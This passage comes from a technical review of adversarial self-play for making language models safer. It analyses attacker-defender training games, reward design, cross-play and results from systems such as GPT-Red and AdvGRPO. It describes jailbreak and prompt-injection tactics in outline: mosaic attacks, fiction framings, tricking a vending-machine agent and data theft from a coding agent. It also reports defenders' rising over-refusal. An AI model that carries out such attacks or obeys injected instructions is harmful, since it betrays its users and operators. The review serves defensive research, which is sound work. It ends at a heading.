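The shared model also did better with the other five attack methods, and so in all 24 comparisons. In each one, separating the roles hurt performance more than removing the replay pool did. Separate models still provided most of the protection, achieving 79.4 of the 83.5 percentage points of improvement on Qwen.

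It's unclear why the shared model did better. Its defender may have learned something from writing attacks, or the separate attacker may have been weaker and given its defender easier practice. The ablation measures only how well the models defend, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The comparison between *MAGIC* and Self-RedTeam favors separate models, but those systems differ in more than whether they share weights.

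### A comparison that would settle it

*The Attacker in the Mirror* changes two things at once, because Self-RedTeam shares its weights and trains all of them, while the new method separates the roles and trains only adapters. The missing control is a single adapter that plays both roles. A complete experiment would train four versions:

| | One set of trained weights | Separate weights for each role |
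|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | one full model | two full models |
| Adapters only | one shared adapter | two adapters |

The shared adapter should have as many trainable weights as the two separate ones combined. All four versions should start from the same model and use the same rewards, judge, seeds and number of examples per role. Each version would need its own tuning, since a learning rate that suits two adapters may not suit a full model. The rule for choosing a checkpoint should be fixed before testing. Several runs of each version would show how much the results vary by chance and how often training collapses.

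After training, every attacker should face every defender, along with attack methods that none of them trained on. If separate weights do better than shared weights with both adapters and full fine-tuning, the roles are probably interfering with each other when they share weights. If adapters do better than full fine-tuning whether or not the roles share weights, the advantage reported for the 3-billion-parameter model probably comes from leaving the original weights unchanged.

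Researchers could also measure gradient conflict throughout training and add a version of the shared model that removes only the conflicting part of each update. If that version caught up with the separate models, gradient conflict would be the likely cause of any gap. Otherwise, they would need to look for another cause, such as how the choice of weights affects the attacker's prompts.

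## Can both sides improve while their rewards sum to a constant?

Reward curves can't show whether sharing weights holds a model back or whether either side is getting better at its job. A reward measures how well a player does against its current opponent, and the opponent is changing too. Both sides can therefore improve, even though one reward can rise only if the other falls when the two sum to a constant.

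### Reward depends on the gap in skill

Suppose that one number, a, describes the attacker's skill and another, d, the defender's, and that an attack succeeds with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Elo ratings, which rank chess players, also give each player a single score. If the attacker's skill a equals the defender's skill d, half of the attacks succeed and each side's average reward is 0.5. If both skills then rise by 2, the gap is still 0, so the average rewards don't change. But the new attacker would beat the old defender 88% of the time, and the old attacker would beat the new defender only 12% of the time.

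Flat rewards are equally compatible with two players who have stood still or got worse. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Change in both skills | New attacker, new defender | New attacker, old defender | Old attacker, new defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise by 2 | 50 | 88 | 12 |
| No change | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fall by 2 | 50 | 12 | 88 |

A training log contains only the first column. Telling the three cases apart requires cross-play, in which researchers save copies of the attacker and the defender during training and match each copy against opponents from earlier and later in training.

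Changes in reward can also be misleading. If the attacker's skill rises by 3 and the defender's by 1, attack success goes from 50% to 88%, and the defender's average reward drops from 0.5 to 0.12. The defender has still improved, since the old attacker would now beat it only 27% of the time.

### When beating the latest opponent isn't progress

The logistic model assumes that a player who does better against one opponent does better against all of them. Game theorists call a game transitive when this holds. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) defines a transitive game as one in which the payoff between two strategies is the difference between their ratings. In the opposite kind of game, every strategy's wins against some opponents are offset by losses to others. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. A player who keeps switching to the move that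 beats the opponent's last one wins after every switch, but returns to the first move after three switches.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) proves that each game in a broad class of zero-sum games can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. It describes transitive games as the natural setting for self-play and argues that the cyclic part needs more sophisticated algorithms. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) says that most real games have both parts. *A-PSRO* (2023) says that methods based on strategy gradients often stagnate in the cyclic part.

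These papers deal with symmetric games, where both players choose from the same strategies. An attacker and a defender don't, but we can make their contest symmetric by having each entrant supply one of each. Entrant 1's attacker then plays entrant 2's defender, and the reverse. In the logistic model, entrant 1 does better if a₁ − d₂ is greater than a₂ − d₁, which is the same as

a₁ + d₁ > a₂ + d₂

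So the sum of an entrant's two skills works as a rating.

The toy game from the first section doesn't allow a rating like this, because neither tactic is better overall. Switching from fiction to splitting raises the attacker's success from 10% to 50% against a defender that specialises in fiction, but lowers it from 70% to 30% against one that specialises in splitting. If a training run cycled between the tactics, each new attacker would beat the defender it had just trained against and do badly against some earlier one.

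Cross-play therefore has to include more than the previous opponent. If a later attacker does better than earlier ones against every saved defender, the run isn't just cycling between strategies. But the defenders all come from the same run and may share a weakness that none of its attackers has found, so tests against outside attackers are still necessary.

### How gradient steps can spiral away from equilibrium

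The toy game also shows why training can cycle. Let x be the share of attacks that use fiction, minus its equilibrium value of ¼. Let y be ½ minus the share of exchanges in which the defender specialises in fiction. The attack success rate is then exactly

0.4 + 0.8xy

The constants don't change either side's incentives, so the attacker tries to raise the product xy and the defender tries to lower it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0.

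The attacker's gradient is y and the defender's is −x. If both take a step of size 0.1 at the same time, their new positions are

- x′ = x + 0.1y
- y′ = y − 0.1x

Squaring these and adding them together cancels the cross terms and leaves

x′² + y′² = 1.01 · (x² + y²)

Every step takes the pair further from equilibrium, and the distance doubles about every 139 steps. A step of size η multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η², so smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. In the toy game, the players' shares would eventually reach their limits of 0 and 1.

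Taking turns helps a little. If the defender responds to the attacker's new position, so that y′ = y − 0.1x′, then x² + y² + 0.1xy never changes, and the players circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance without reaching it.

A pull like that of a KL penalty can stop the spiral. Suppose that each player is drawn towards zero with a strength of 0.2. With simultaneous steps, the updates become

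- x′ = x + 0.1(y − 0.2x) = 0.98x + 0.1y
- y′ = y + 0.1(−x − 0.2y) = 0.98y − 0.1x

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 0.98² + 0.1² = 0.9704, so the distance halves about every 46 steps. A pull of 0.05 would be slightly too weak, because the factor would be 1.000025.

This example favours the penalty, because the point it pulls towards happens to be the equilibrium. A language model's KL penalty pulls it towards the model it started as, which need not be the equilibrium. If the pull here were towards x = 1 and y = 0, training would be stable, but the players would settle at about x = 0.04 and y = −0.19 instead of at the equilibrium.

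In this game, the zero-sum rewards produce the spiral. The term that stops it penalises both players for moving away, so it isn't zero-sum. This counts against the claim that complementary rewards stabilise training by themselves.

### What theory proves about average play

There is a stronger theoretical case for complementary rewards, but it concerns the players' average strategies over all of training. It rests on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by using the best fixed strategy against the same sequence of opponents. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) describes the classical result that if both players' regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, their average strategies approach the set of Nash equilibria.

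The proof is short. Let U be the attacker's total reward over T rounds, and let R_A and R_D be the two players' regrets.

1. By the definition of regret, the best fixed attack against the defender's average strategy earns (U + R_A)/T per round.
2. Likewise, the best fixed defence holds the attacker's average strategy to (U − R_D)/T per round.
3. The difference is (R_A + R_D)/T. If regret grows more slowly than T, this shrinks to zero, and neither player can gain much by leaving its average strategy.

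The constant sum matters in the third step because it makes the same U appear in both lines and cancel. If the rewards did not sum to a constant, low regret would lead only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which neither player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The players' average strategies would not necessarily form a Nash equilibrium.

The result doesn't guarantee that the players' current strategies converge. In the turn-taking version of the product game, two players who start at a distance of 1 from equilibrium are still about that far away after 1,000 steps, though the average values of x and y are both within about 0.02 of zero. The average of y is small because each step moves x by 0.1 times y. The sum of all the y values is therefore ten times the net movement of x, which stays small because the players move around a closed loop.

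Three things prevent a direct application to language models.

- The theorem assumes a finite game in which each player learns the exact expected reward of every action it could have taken. A language-model attacker writes a few prompts per seed and gets an imperfect judge's score for each.
- Low regret means competing with the best fixed strategy available, including ones the player has never tried. Gradient steps on a neural network come with no such guarantee, and an attacker may never write the prompt that would have worked best.
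- Using the average strategy would mean choosing a saved checkpoint at random for each conversation. Averaging the weights isn't equivalent, and neither is using the final checkpoint, which is what a developer would normally release.

Soleymani and Piliouras's algorithm keeps regret below a fixed limit however long the game lasts, so the error in the average falls in proportion to 1/T. The guaranteed error for Hedge, an older method, falls as 1/√T. The faster rate also relies on the rewards being exact.

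Practical systems can use part of the idea by training against a range of opponents, which makes it harder to gain reward from a tactic that works against only the latest one. OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published attempt to do this.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026. Its main purpose is to find prompt injections, which are instructions meant to make a model disobey the people it works for. An indirect injection is placed in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. In a direct injection, the user attempts to override the developer's instructions. GPT-Red is also trained to draw out harmful replies, though less extensively, according to Wallace and colleagues.

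Most of the training scenarios are built from tasks that OpenAI already used to teach its models ordinary skills. The system interrupts a defender partway through a task and lets GPT-Red edit one designated item, such as a search result or a small set of files. GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original item, and it can query the defender a limited number of times before submitting its attack. The defender then resumes the task.

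Programs and language-model graders check every attack GPT-Red submits. They reject edits outside the permitted area and, in some scenarios, attacks that are too long or in the wrong format. When the aim is to draw out harmful text, they also reject conversations that would be implausible for a real user, and prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for it in another form. Without these checks, GPT-Red could earn reward for attacks that expose no real weakness.

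GPT-Red's rewards vary by scenario, and some are zero-sum or close to it. The "typically asymmetric" rewards mentioned earlier also require the defender to finish its original task, so both sides fail if the defender ignores an injection but abandons the user's request. For direct injections, a program checks whether the defender kept to its instructions and rewards whichever side succeeded, "often symmetrically". For harmful requests, the attacker tries to raise a harmfulness score and the defender tries to lower the same score. The paper doesn't compare symmetric with asymmetric rewards on the same task.

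GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained on all the scenarios against a suite of earlier models up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training also included some of the ordinary training tasks so that it would keep skills such as following instructions. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest published reinforcement-learning run for safety.

### Did GPT-Red's training make progress or go in circles?

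To study the training process, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments on direct injections, with an attacker that had not been trained to refuse requests and a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. Attack success rose and fell repeatedly. They interpret each fall as the defender learning to resist one strategy, after which the attacker switches to another.

Players cycling through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, could produce the same curve, so the cross-play results are more informative. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved version of the defender, and the earliest attackers did poorly. In a purely cyclic game, the later attackers would have done worse against some of the older defenders. The defenders' robustness on separate tests also rose fairly steadily during training.

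This is good evidence that both sides can improve together. It may also be evidence about zero-sum rewards, since the rewards were often symmetric in the direct-injection scenarios, but the paper doesn't give the reward rule for these runs. The cross-play covers only one type of task.

The choice of opponents made a large difference. When the attacker trained against a defender that wasn't learning, it became good at beating that defender but did worse against others and was more likely to rely on a few kinds of attack. In preliminary self-play runs with only one defender, attackers often collapsed in the same way. The controlled experiments also seem to have used a single defender, but their attackers didn't collapse.

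Wallace and colleagues responded by adding many defenders with different strengths, so that the attacker would learn to look for each one's weaknesses. As a check, they trained an attacker against nine frozen models and replayed each successful attack against the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent.

GPT-Red also did well against models and systems outside its training. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* (2026) reports that, in a replica of a public prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Part of this advantage comes from being able to test drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no red-team training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it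 could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

Two further tests used complete agents. GPT-Red achieved all three goals against the agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, including selling an expensive item for $0.50. In ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

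### What GPT-5.6's robustness adds

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by GPT-Red, alongside the model's ordinary tasks, but GPT-5.6 wasn't an opponent in GPT-Red's self-play. For one test, OpenAI ranked the attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For other tests, it held back whole datasets and the entire field of agentic coding from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case.

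When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. After correcting a grading error, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 had also resisted all of the human-written attacks from the competition. On one difficult class of direct injections, it defended successfully 95.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure of a 0.05% failure rate on GPT-Red's own direct injections, with no change in scores for capability or over-refusal. If so, the gains didn't come from refusing more of everything. The Decoder notes that about 3.8% of the stronger injections still succeed. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 of them would have a 54% chance of at least one success.

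All of these results come from the developer, and many of the tests are internal. GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in far more than its exposure to GPT-Red, and OpenAI had been using attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2. Without a version of GPT-5.6 trained on everything except those attacks, it's impossible to say how much of the improvement they caused.

In terms of the logistic model, GPT-5.6 is a new defender facing an old attacker. The low success rates are what we'd expect if the defender had improved, but we can't tell from them how well GPT-Red would do after more training against GPT-5.6.

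### Measuring both roles in *Reflections and Fragments*

*Reflections and Fragments* measures the two roles separately in its self-play experiments. It trains three models on mosaic attacks, which spread innocent-looking prompts over three turns, and uses a separate adapter for each role. Training used 815 harmful and 900 harmless seeds and ran for 65 steps with Qwen, 80 with Gemma and 90 with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a smaller model.

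The table gives attack success rates in percent. Rates involving a trained attacker or defender are averages over three checkpoints. An effective attacker should raise the rate in the second column of figures, and an effective defender should lower it in the third.

| Model | Test | Neither role trained | Only attacker trained | Only defender trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Held-out seeds | 17.0 | 29.0 | 7.7 |
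| | AdvBench | 22.4 | 26.4 | 7.1 |
| | WildJailbreak | 15.4 | 17.8 | 7.3 |
| Gemma | Held-out seeds | 63.0 | 74.3 | 48.5 |
| | AdvBench | 69.9 | 80.3 | 52.5 |
| | WildJailbreak | 42.1 | 50.8 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | Held-out seeds | 7.5 | 17.3 | 4.6 |
| | AdvBench | 6.0 | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| | WildJailbreak | 6.0 | 8.4 | 3.8 |

All 18 changes are in the desired direction, but some could easily be due to chance. The paper tested each checkpoint separately on AdvBench and WildJailbreak, giving six comparisons per role for each model. Gemma's attacker was significantly better in all six and its defender in five. Qwen's defender was significantly better in all six, but its attacker in only one. For DeepSeek, only one comparison was significant for each role.

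An appendix reports that 475 of AdvBench's 520 harmful goals were among the training seeds, so AdvBench is a weaker test of generalization than the main text implies when it treats the benchmark as outside the training distribution. WildJailbreak has no such overlap, and the attackers for all three models gain less on it than on the held-out seeds. The paper suggests that many WildJailbreak requests can't be split into innocent-looking parts, which limits how well any attacker can do.

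The defenders' gains also came with more over-refusal. On AdvBench's matched harmless prompts, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 1.9% to 7.6% and Gemma's from 0% to 5.5%. The WildJailbreak calculation showed that extra refusals could explain much of Gemma's apparent improvement on that benchmark, but not Qwen's.

### A four-way test

For Qwen's strongest checkpoint, the paper also reports a test of the trained attacker against the trained defender. The test used 1,040 harmful goals from AdvBench and WildJailbreak, and the attacker revised its approach during the conversation. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

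| | Untrained defender | Trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 18.6 | 8.2 |
| Trained attacker | 23.5 | 10.9 |

The attacker's success rate fell from 18.6% when neither role was trained to 10.9% when both were, even though the attacker had improved. The trained attacker succeeded more often than the untrained one against both defenders, and the trained defender did better than the untrained one against both attackers. That rules out the pattern in the toy game, where each tactic is better against one defender and worse against the other.

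The logistic model fits these results well. Converting each success rate P into a skill gap, log(P / (1 − P)), gives the attacker a gain of 0.30 against the untrained defender and 0.31 against the trained one. The defender's gain is 0.94 against the untrained attacker and 0.92 against the trained one. Combining the two gains measured against untrained opponents, the model predicts that 10.7% of attacks should succeed when both roles are trained. The actual rate is 10.9%.

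Both roles improved, the defender about three times as much as the attacker on this scale. The estimate comes from one run per condition at the best checkpoint, so it may be somewhat optimistic. The evidence is weaker for the attacker's gain (p = 0.036 against the trained defender) than for the defender's gains (p far below 0.001).

A single skill score can't measure how well a defender resists different kinds of attack. The researchers also tried Crescendo, an existing method that escalates gradually over a conversation, using each untrained model as the attacker. Its success rate fell from 73% to 61% against Gemma, but only from 28% to 27% against Qwen. Qwen's defender had become much better at resisting one family of multi-turn attacks but showed no detectable improvement against another in this test. Its gains were also uneven across topics, and attack success on AdvBench's requests about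 drugs rose from 6% to 18%.

The rewards in these experiments weren't exactly zero-sum. Part of each reward tracked how far the conversation had progressed towards harm, and that part cancelled out between attacker and defender. The rest depended on the judge's final verdict. The two rewards added up to 0 if the attack succeeded, 0.2 if it partly succeeded, −0.3 if the defender refused a real attack, and −1 if the attacker never posed a real threat. The last case gives the attacker a reason to make a serious attempt even when it expects to lose.

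*Reflections and Fragments* argues that this departure from zero-sum is limited. Half the sum of the two rewards can vary by at most Δ, and at any equilibrium of the game used in training, neither player could gain more than Δ in the underlying zero-sum game by changing only its own strategy. The paper gives Δ as 0.50, but its figures for half the sum range from −0.50 to 0.10, so Δ should be 0.60. The bound is loose, since progress towards harm is worth at most 1.5. It also applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, and the paper doesn't claim that it does.

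### Conditions under which both sides have improved

MAGIC comes closest to showing joint improvement under a strictly constant sum. Its attacker and defender both improved against their original opponents, but the trained attacker did no better than an untrained one against the trained defender. Some of the attacker's improvement against the original defender may also have come from the examples it imitated before the game began.

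In all three systems, the attacker and defender had separate trainable weights. GPT-Red was already fairly capable because it began as a frontier model, and MAGIC's attacker got a head start by learning from worked examples. DeepSeek, which had neither advantage, often copied the harmful request word for word before training, and its gains were the least consistent. All three systems also gave the defender harmless requests or ordinary tasks, so that refusing everything would reduce its reward.

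The attacker and defender may not need separate weights. Safety Self-Play used one shared model for both roles, and it also ended up as a strong attacker and a much safer defender, though how much its attacks improved during training is unknown. Training against varied opponents seems to matter most for keeping the attacker versatile, and only GPT-Red trained against a large population of opponents.

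Keeping a KL penalty throughout training doesn't seem essential either, at least in short runs. MAGIC trained for 200 steps without one, and the main Qwen and Gemma runs in *Reflections and Fragments* used one only for the first 40 steps. In the product game, removing the pull would restart the outward spiral, but with a step size of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium would grow by only 13% over the 25 steps that remained in the Qwen run.

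## How does the attacker's side of the game fail?

Both sides can improve only while the attacker keeps finding real weaknesses, and complementary rewards don't guarantee that it will. An attacker can fail so often that it has nothing to learn from. It can also settle on one kind of attack, or be rewarded for attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successful.

### When every attack fails

Several of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of prompts for each harmful goal, and GRPO normalises their rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Self-RedTeam normalises rewards in much the same way, but for each role instead of within each group.

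Suppose the attacker writes eight prompts, and each gets a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the judge's verdicts have no effect. If one works, the mean is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33. The successful prompt gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and the other seven get about −0.38 each.

If each attack works with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is

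1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight exchanges include both successes and failures is 83% when p is 20%, 34% when p is 5% and 8% when p is 1%. As the defender gets safer, most of the training signal therefore disappears for both sides. If the same eight exchanges train both sides and all have the same outcome, both sides' advantages are zero. The rewards look the same whether the defender has become robust or the attacker is just weak.

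*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how often groups of 16 attacks mixed successes and failures in three training runs. Early in training, about 4% of attacks worked and only 39% of groups were mixed. By the end, 40% of attacks worked and 89% of groups were mixed. These attackers got past the difficult early stage, but a weaker attacker, or one facing a stronger defender, might have stayed stuck there.

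### Giving the attacker a head start

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defender dominates when neither model has practised its role beforehand, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. Their system, AdvGRPO, therefore first trains the attacker alone against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then pairs it with a fresh defender. The attacker and defender are separate models with their own adapters, and they take turns learning, ten steps at a time, for up to 500 steps.

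GPT-4.1 also acts as the judge, scoring each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it serves the harmful goal. The attacker's reward is that score, and the defender's is 1 minus that score. Half of the defender's training requests are harmless, and on those it is rewarded for being helpful.

The attacker has a second reward, with half the weight of the first, for writing a coherent prompt that stays true to the goal and follows its assigned strategy. The defender loses nothing when the attacker earns this reward, so the full game isn't zero-sum. But the second reward gives the attacker something to learn from even when all its prompts fail, because those prompts can still differ in quality.

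A 9-billion-parameter Qwen attacker that reasons before it writes succeeded on 0% of AdvBench's goals before training, because it often classified the task as adversarial and censored its output. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a third reward for reasoning that stayed committed to the task. That reward started near zero and rose after about ten steps, and the trained model succeeded on 79.1% of the goals. They didn't train a version without the extra rewards, so we can't tell how well it would have done with the judge's score as its only reward.

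Removing a model's safety training isn't an adequate substitute for training it to attack. A Llama model without its refusal behaviour succeeded on only 14.1% of AdvBench's goals with a single prompt, while a trained Qwen attacker of similar size succeeded on 72.5%.

The next table compares the resulting defenders, all based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The first four rows give attack success rates in percent, and the last two give the share of harmless requests answered. The last two columns show AdvGRPO with a smaller and a larger attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from the AdvGame paper.

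| Test | Before training | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | 7B attacker | 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 31.7 | 21.2 |
| DAN | 39.3 | 36.6 | 10.3 | 25.7 | 24.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 99.2 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 88.8 |
| XSTest, harmless | 95.6 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 95.6 | 93.6 |

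The larger attacker produced a safer defender, but that defender refused more harmless requests, especially those that resemble attacks. Each AdvGRPO column comes from a single run, so some of the difference could be chance.

In a separate comparison with three runs per version, removing the attacker's head start raised the average success rate on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%. The results without the head start varied widely (standard deviation 16.9 points), so the comparison supports the explanation only weakly.

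Bullwinkel and colleagues use the version of the defender saved when the attacker's reward levels off. They say that neither side improves after that, and that more training could overfit the defender to a narrow set of attacks. The risk of overfitting is real, but a level reward doesn't show that learning has stopped. Showing that would require cross-play between models saved before and after the plateau.

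Training against several defenders is another way to keep giving the attacker a useful training signal. If attacks work 1% of the time against the strongest defender and 20% against a weaker one, the weaker one provides about ten times as many informative groups. The attacker would at least learn something from these, though it might learn tricks that work only on weak defenders.

Replaying past failures also helps both roles. If the attacker succeeds 1% of the time, one attempt at a goal has an 8% chance of producing an informative group, while ten attempts have a 55% chance of producing at least one. The defender can train on stored prompts that once succeeded against it, even when all of the attacker's new prompts fail.

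### How attacks narrow

An attacker that succeeds often can still stop exploring. Liu and colleagues compared an attacker trained against a fixed defender with one trained through self-play. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse, as measured using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks. After self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The starting model also gave the self-play attacks a much lower probability, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of novelty, although awkward writing would have the same effect.

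However, a third version, which used self-play without private reasoning, produced the least diverse attacks. Its defender was learning too, so training the defender isn't enough to keep attacks varied.

Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their attackers settle on a few framings, mostly requests for help with a thriller or crime novel. Tava tried to reproduce this loss of diversity under controlled conditions. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful goals and received a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained on pairs of replies, learning to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it had given.

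The defender learns from preferences and has no numerical reward, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum. The two sides still have opposite aims, since the defender can learn from every successful attack.

Tava measured diversity on 26 goals that weren't used in training. The attacker wrote eight prompts for each goal, and Tava averaged the distance between the embeddings of prompts for the same goal. Dividing this average by the untrained attacker's gives the share of diversity retained, so 0.6 means that 40% was lost.

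After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the three runs had retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Against the untrained defender, the attackers' first attempts worked on at most 4% of the goals before training and on between 58% and 85% afterward.

Part of the apparent loss of diversity comes from longer prompts, whose embeddings tend to be closer together. Comparing prompts of similar length raises the retained shares to between 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also stopped training after seeing that diversity had fallen below the chosen threshold of 0.75, so the estimates may somewhat understate diversity.

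The attacker also came to rely more on fiction and other hypothetical framings, which rose from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. In one run, these framings made up only 32%, and three other tactics each accounted for at least 17%. That run still lost as much diversity by the embedding measure, which suggests that prompts can become more alike even while an attacker keeps using several tactics.

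### What causes the narrowing

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) examined six possible causes of the attacker's loss of diversity. The defender might learn to block all but a few attacks. Some attacks might work better than others, and training might amplify their advantage. The other three were technical: a limit of 512 prompts per update, a few unusually large updates, and flaws in the measure of diversity.

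Tava compared three versions with one run each. The first repeated the earlier setup, the second kept the defender fixed, and the third halved the attacker's learning rate.

| | Learning defender | Fixed defender | Learning defender, half the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retained after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
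| Attacks that worked after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacks narrowed sooner against the fixed defender, so a learning defender can't be the main cause of the narrowing. The limit on prompts had little effect, because the prompts chosen for training were as diverse as the rest. With half the learning rate, the updates were small but the attacks still lost almost 30% of their diversity, so large updates can't be the main cause either. Prompt length again explained some of the drop, but not all.

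That leaves the difference in success rates and the training that acts on it. In the three earlier runs, successful attacks were less diverse than attacks in general at all 72 updates. In the new runs, prompts that resembled a recent success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to work than other prompts. This advantage was about the same with a fixed defender.

By the end of the run with a learning defender, between 83% and 88% of the attacker's training prompts began with the same four words. Over the last six updates, those prompts worked 62% of the time and the others 52%, so the attacker had largely stopped using approaches that were nearly as good.

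The reward explains why a small advantage can lead to such a large imbalance. If the attacker uses the better opening for a share s of its prompts, its average success rate is

0.52 + 0.10s

This is highest at s = 1. The better opening earns 0.10 more reward however dominant it has become, and the attacker gets no extra reward for keeping an alternative in use.

In a zero-sum game, the defender is supposed to stop this by concentrating on the common attack until that attack loses its advantage, as in the toy game's equilibrium, where both tactics succeed 40% of the time. The gap of ten percentage points shows that Tava's defender hadn't done so. The defender trained for about 12 steps in each round, while the attacker trained for up to 128, and Tava cautions that more extensive defender training could have a different effect.

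The explanation remains tentative. Tava didn't change the reward to see whether the narrowing would stop, and didn't measure whether each update made the rewarded prompts more likely. It also ran each version only once, and chance has a large effect on a single run. The first two versions were identical until the first defender update, but their diversity scores already differed by 0.16 by then.

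### Do the diversity results conflict?

In all the studies, attacks narrow faster against a fixed defender than against a learning one, but the benefit of a learning defender seems to last longer in some studies than in others. After 12 updates, Tava's attacker was 80% more diverse with a learning defender than with a fixed one. After 24, it was only 6% more diverse, and in a fresh sample of prompts it was slightly less diverse. The benefit a study finds can therefore depend on when it stops training.

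Even the late result is consistent with a small lasting benefit from a learning defender. The four attackers trained at the full learning rate against learning defenders, including those from the three earlier runs, retained between 0.55 and 0.64 of their diversity, while the attacker with the fixed defender retained 0.52.

The measurements also use different comparisons. The 17.8% figure from Liu and colleagues compares two trained attackers, while Tava compares each attacker with its untrained self. An attacker could therefore lose 40% of its diversity and still be 17.8% more diverse than another that had lost more. Liu and colleagues also seem to have compared prompts written for many different seeds, whereas Tava compared prompts for the same goal. An attacker with one good approach for each topic would look varied by Liu and colleagues' method but repetitive by Tava's.

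The results partly conflict, because Liu and colleagues say that self-play kept diversity high throughout training. But their attacker used private reasoning, trained on harmless seeds as well as harmful ones, and faced a defender that learned at every step. Any of these might have kept its attacks varied for longer. The results are compatible if a learning defender slows the narrowing by an amount that depends on how quickly the defender learns. They don't support the claim that an adaptive defender is enough to prevent narrowing.

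### Paying for variety

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to make the attacker's writing more random by adding a bonus for entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Attackers trained with the bonus scored 0.34 for embedding diversity, compared with 0.30 without it, but their success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. A slightly larger bonus made the attacks incoherent. A second method, which adjusted the updates to keep entropy steady, didn't change diversity or success by much.

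Neither method led to substantially different strategies. A model's opening words can vary widely even when it almost always writes a story. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a reward for variety should compare strategies or meanings instead of individual tokens. They suggest rewarding attacks that differ from earlier ones, or from others in the same group, but they didn't test this.

Tava's figures give a rough idea of how large such a reward would have to be. The dominant opening had an advantage of between 5 and 16 percentage points. If a success is worth 1, unusual prompts would need a bonus of 0.05 to 0.16 to be equally attractive. The earlier argument about equilibrium guarantees implies that a bonus of up to 0.16 would also let the attacker ignore a weakness worth less than that, which may be acceptable in exchange for a wider search.

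If failed attacks can earn the novelty bonus, the attacker gets a signal even when a whole group fails, but that signal favours prompts that are merely unusual. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight attacks in a group fail and one earns a novelty bonus of 0.01, that prompt gets an advantage of about 2.65, almost the same as if it had been the group's only success. Restricting the bonus to successful attacks avoids this problem but gives no signal to an attacker that never succeeds.

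Training an attacker against several defenders with different weaknesses encourages varied attacks without a separate diversity bonus. An attacker whose attack works on only one defender gets less reward on average than one that adapts to each. OpenAI began training GPT-Red against several defenders after attackers trained against a single defender often collapsed. The benefit is smaller if the defenders are all copies of one model and share its weaknesses.

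### When the judge makes mistakes

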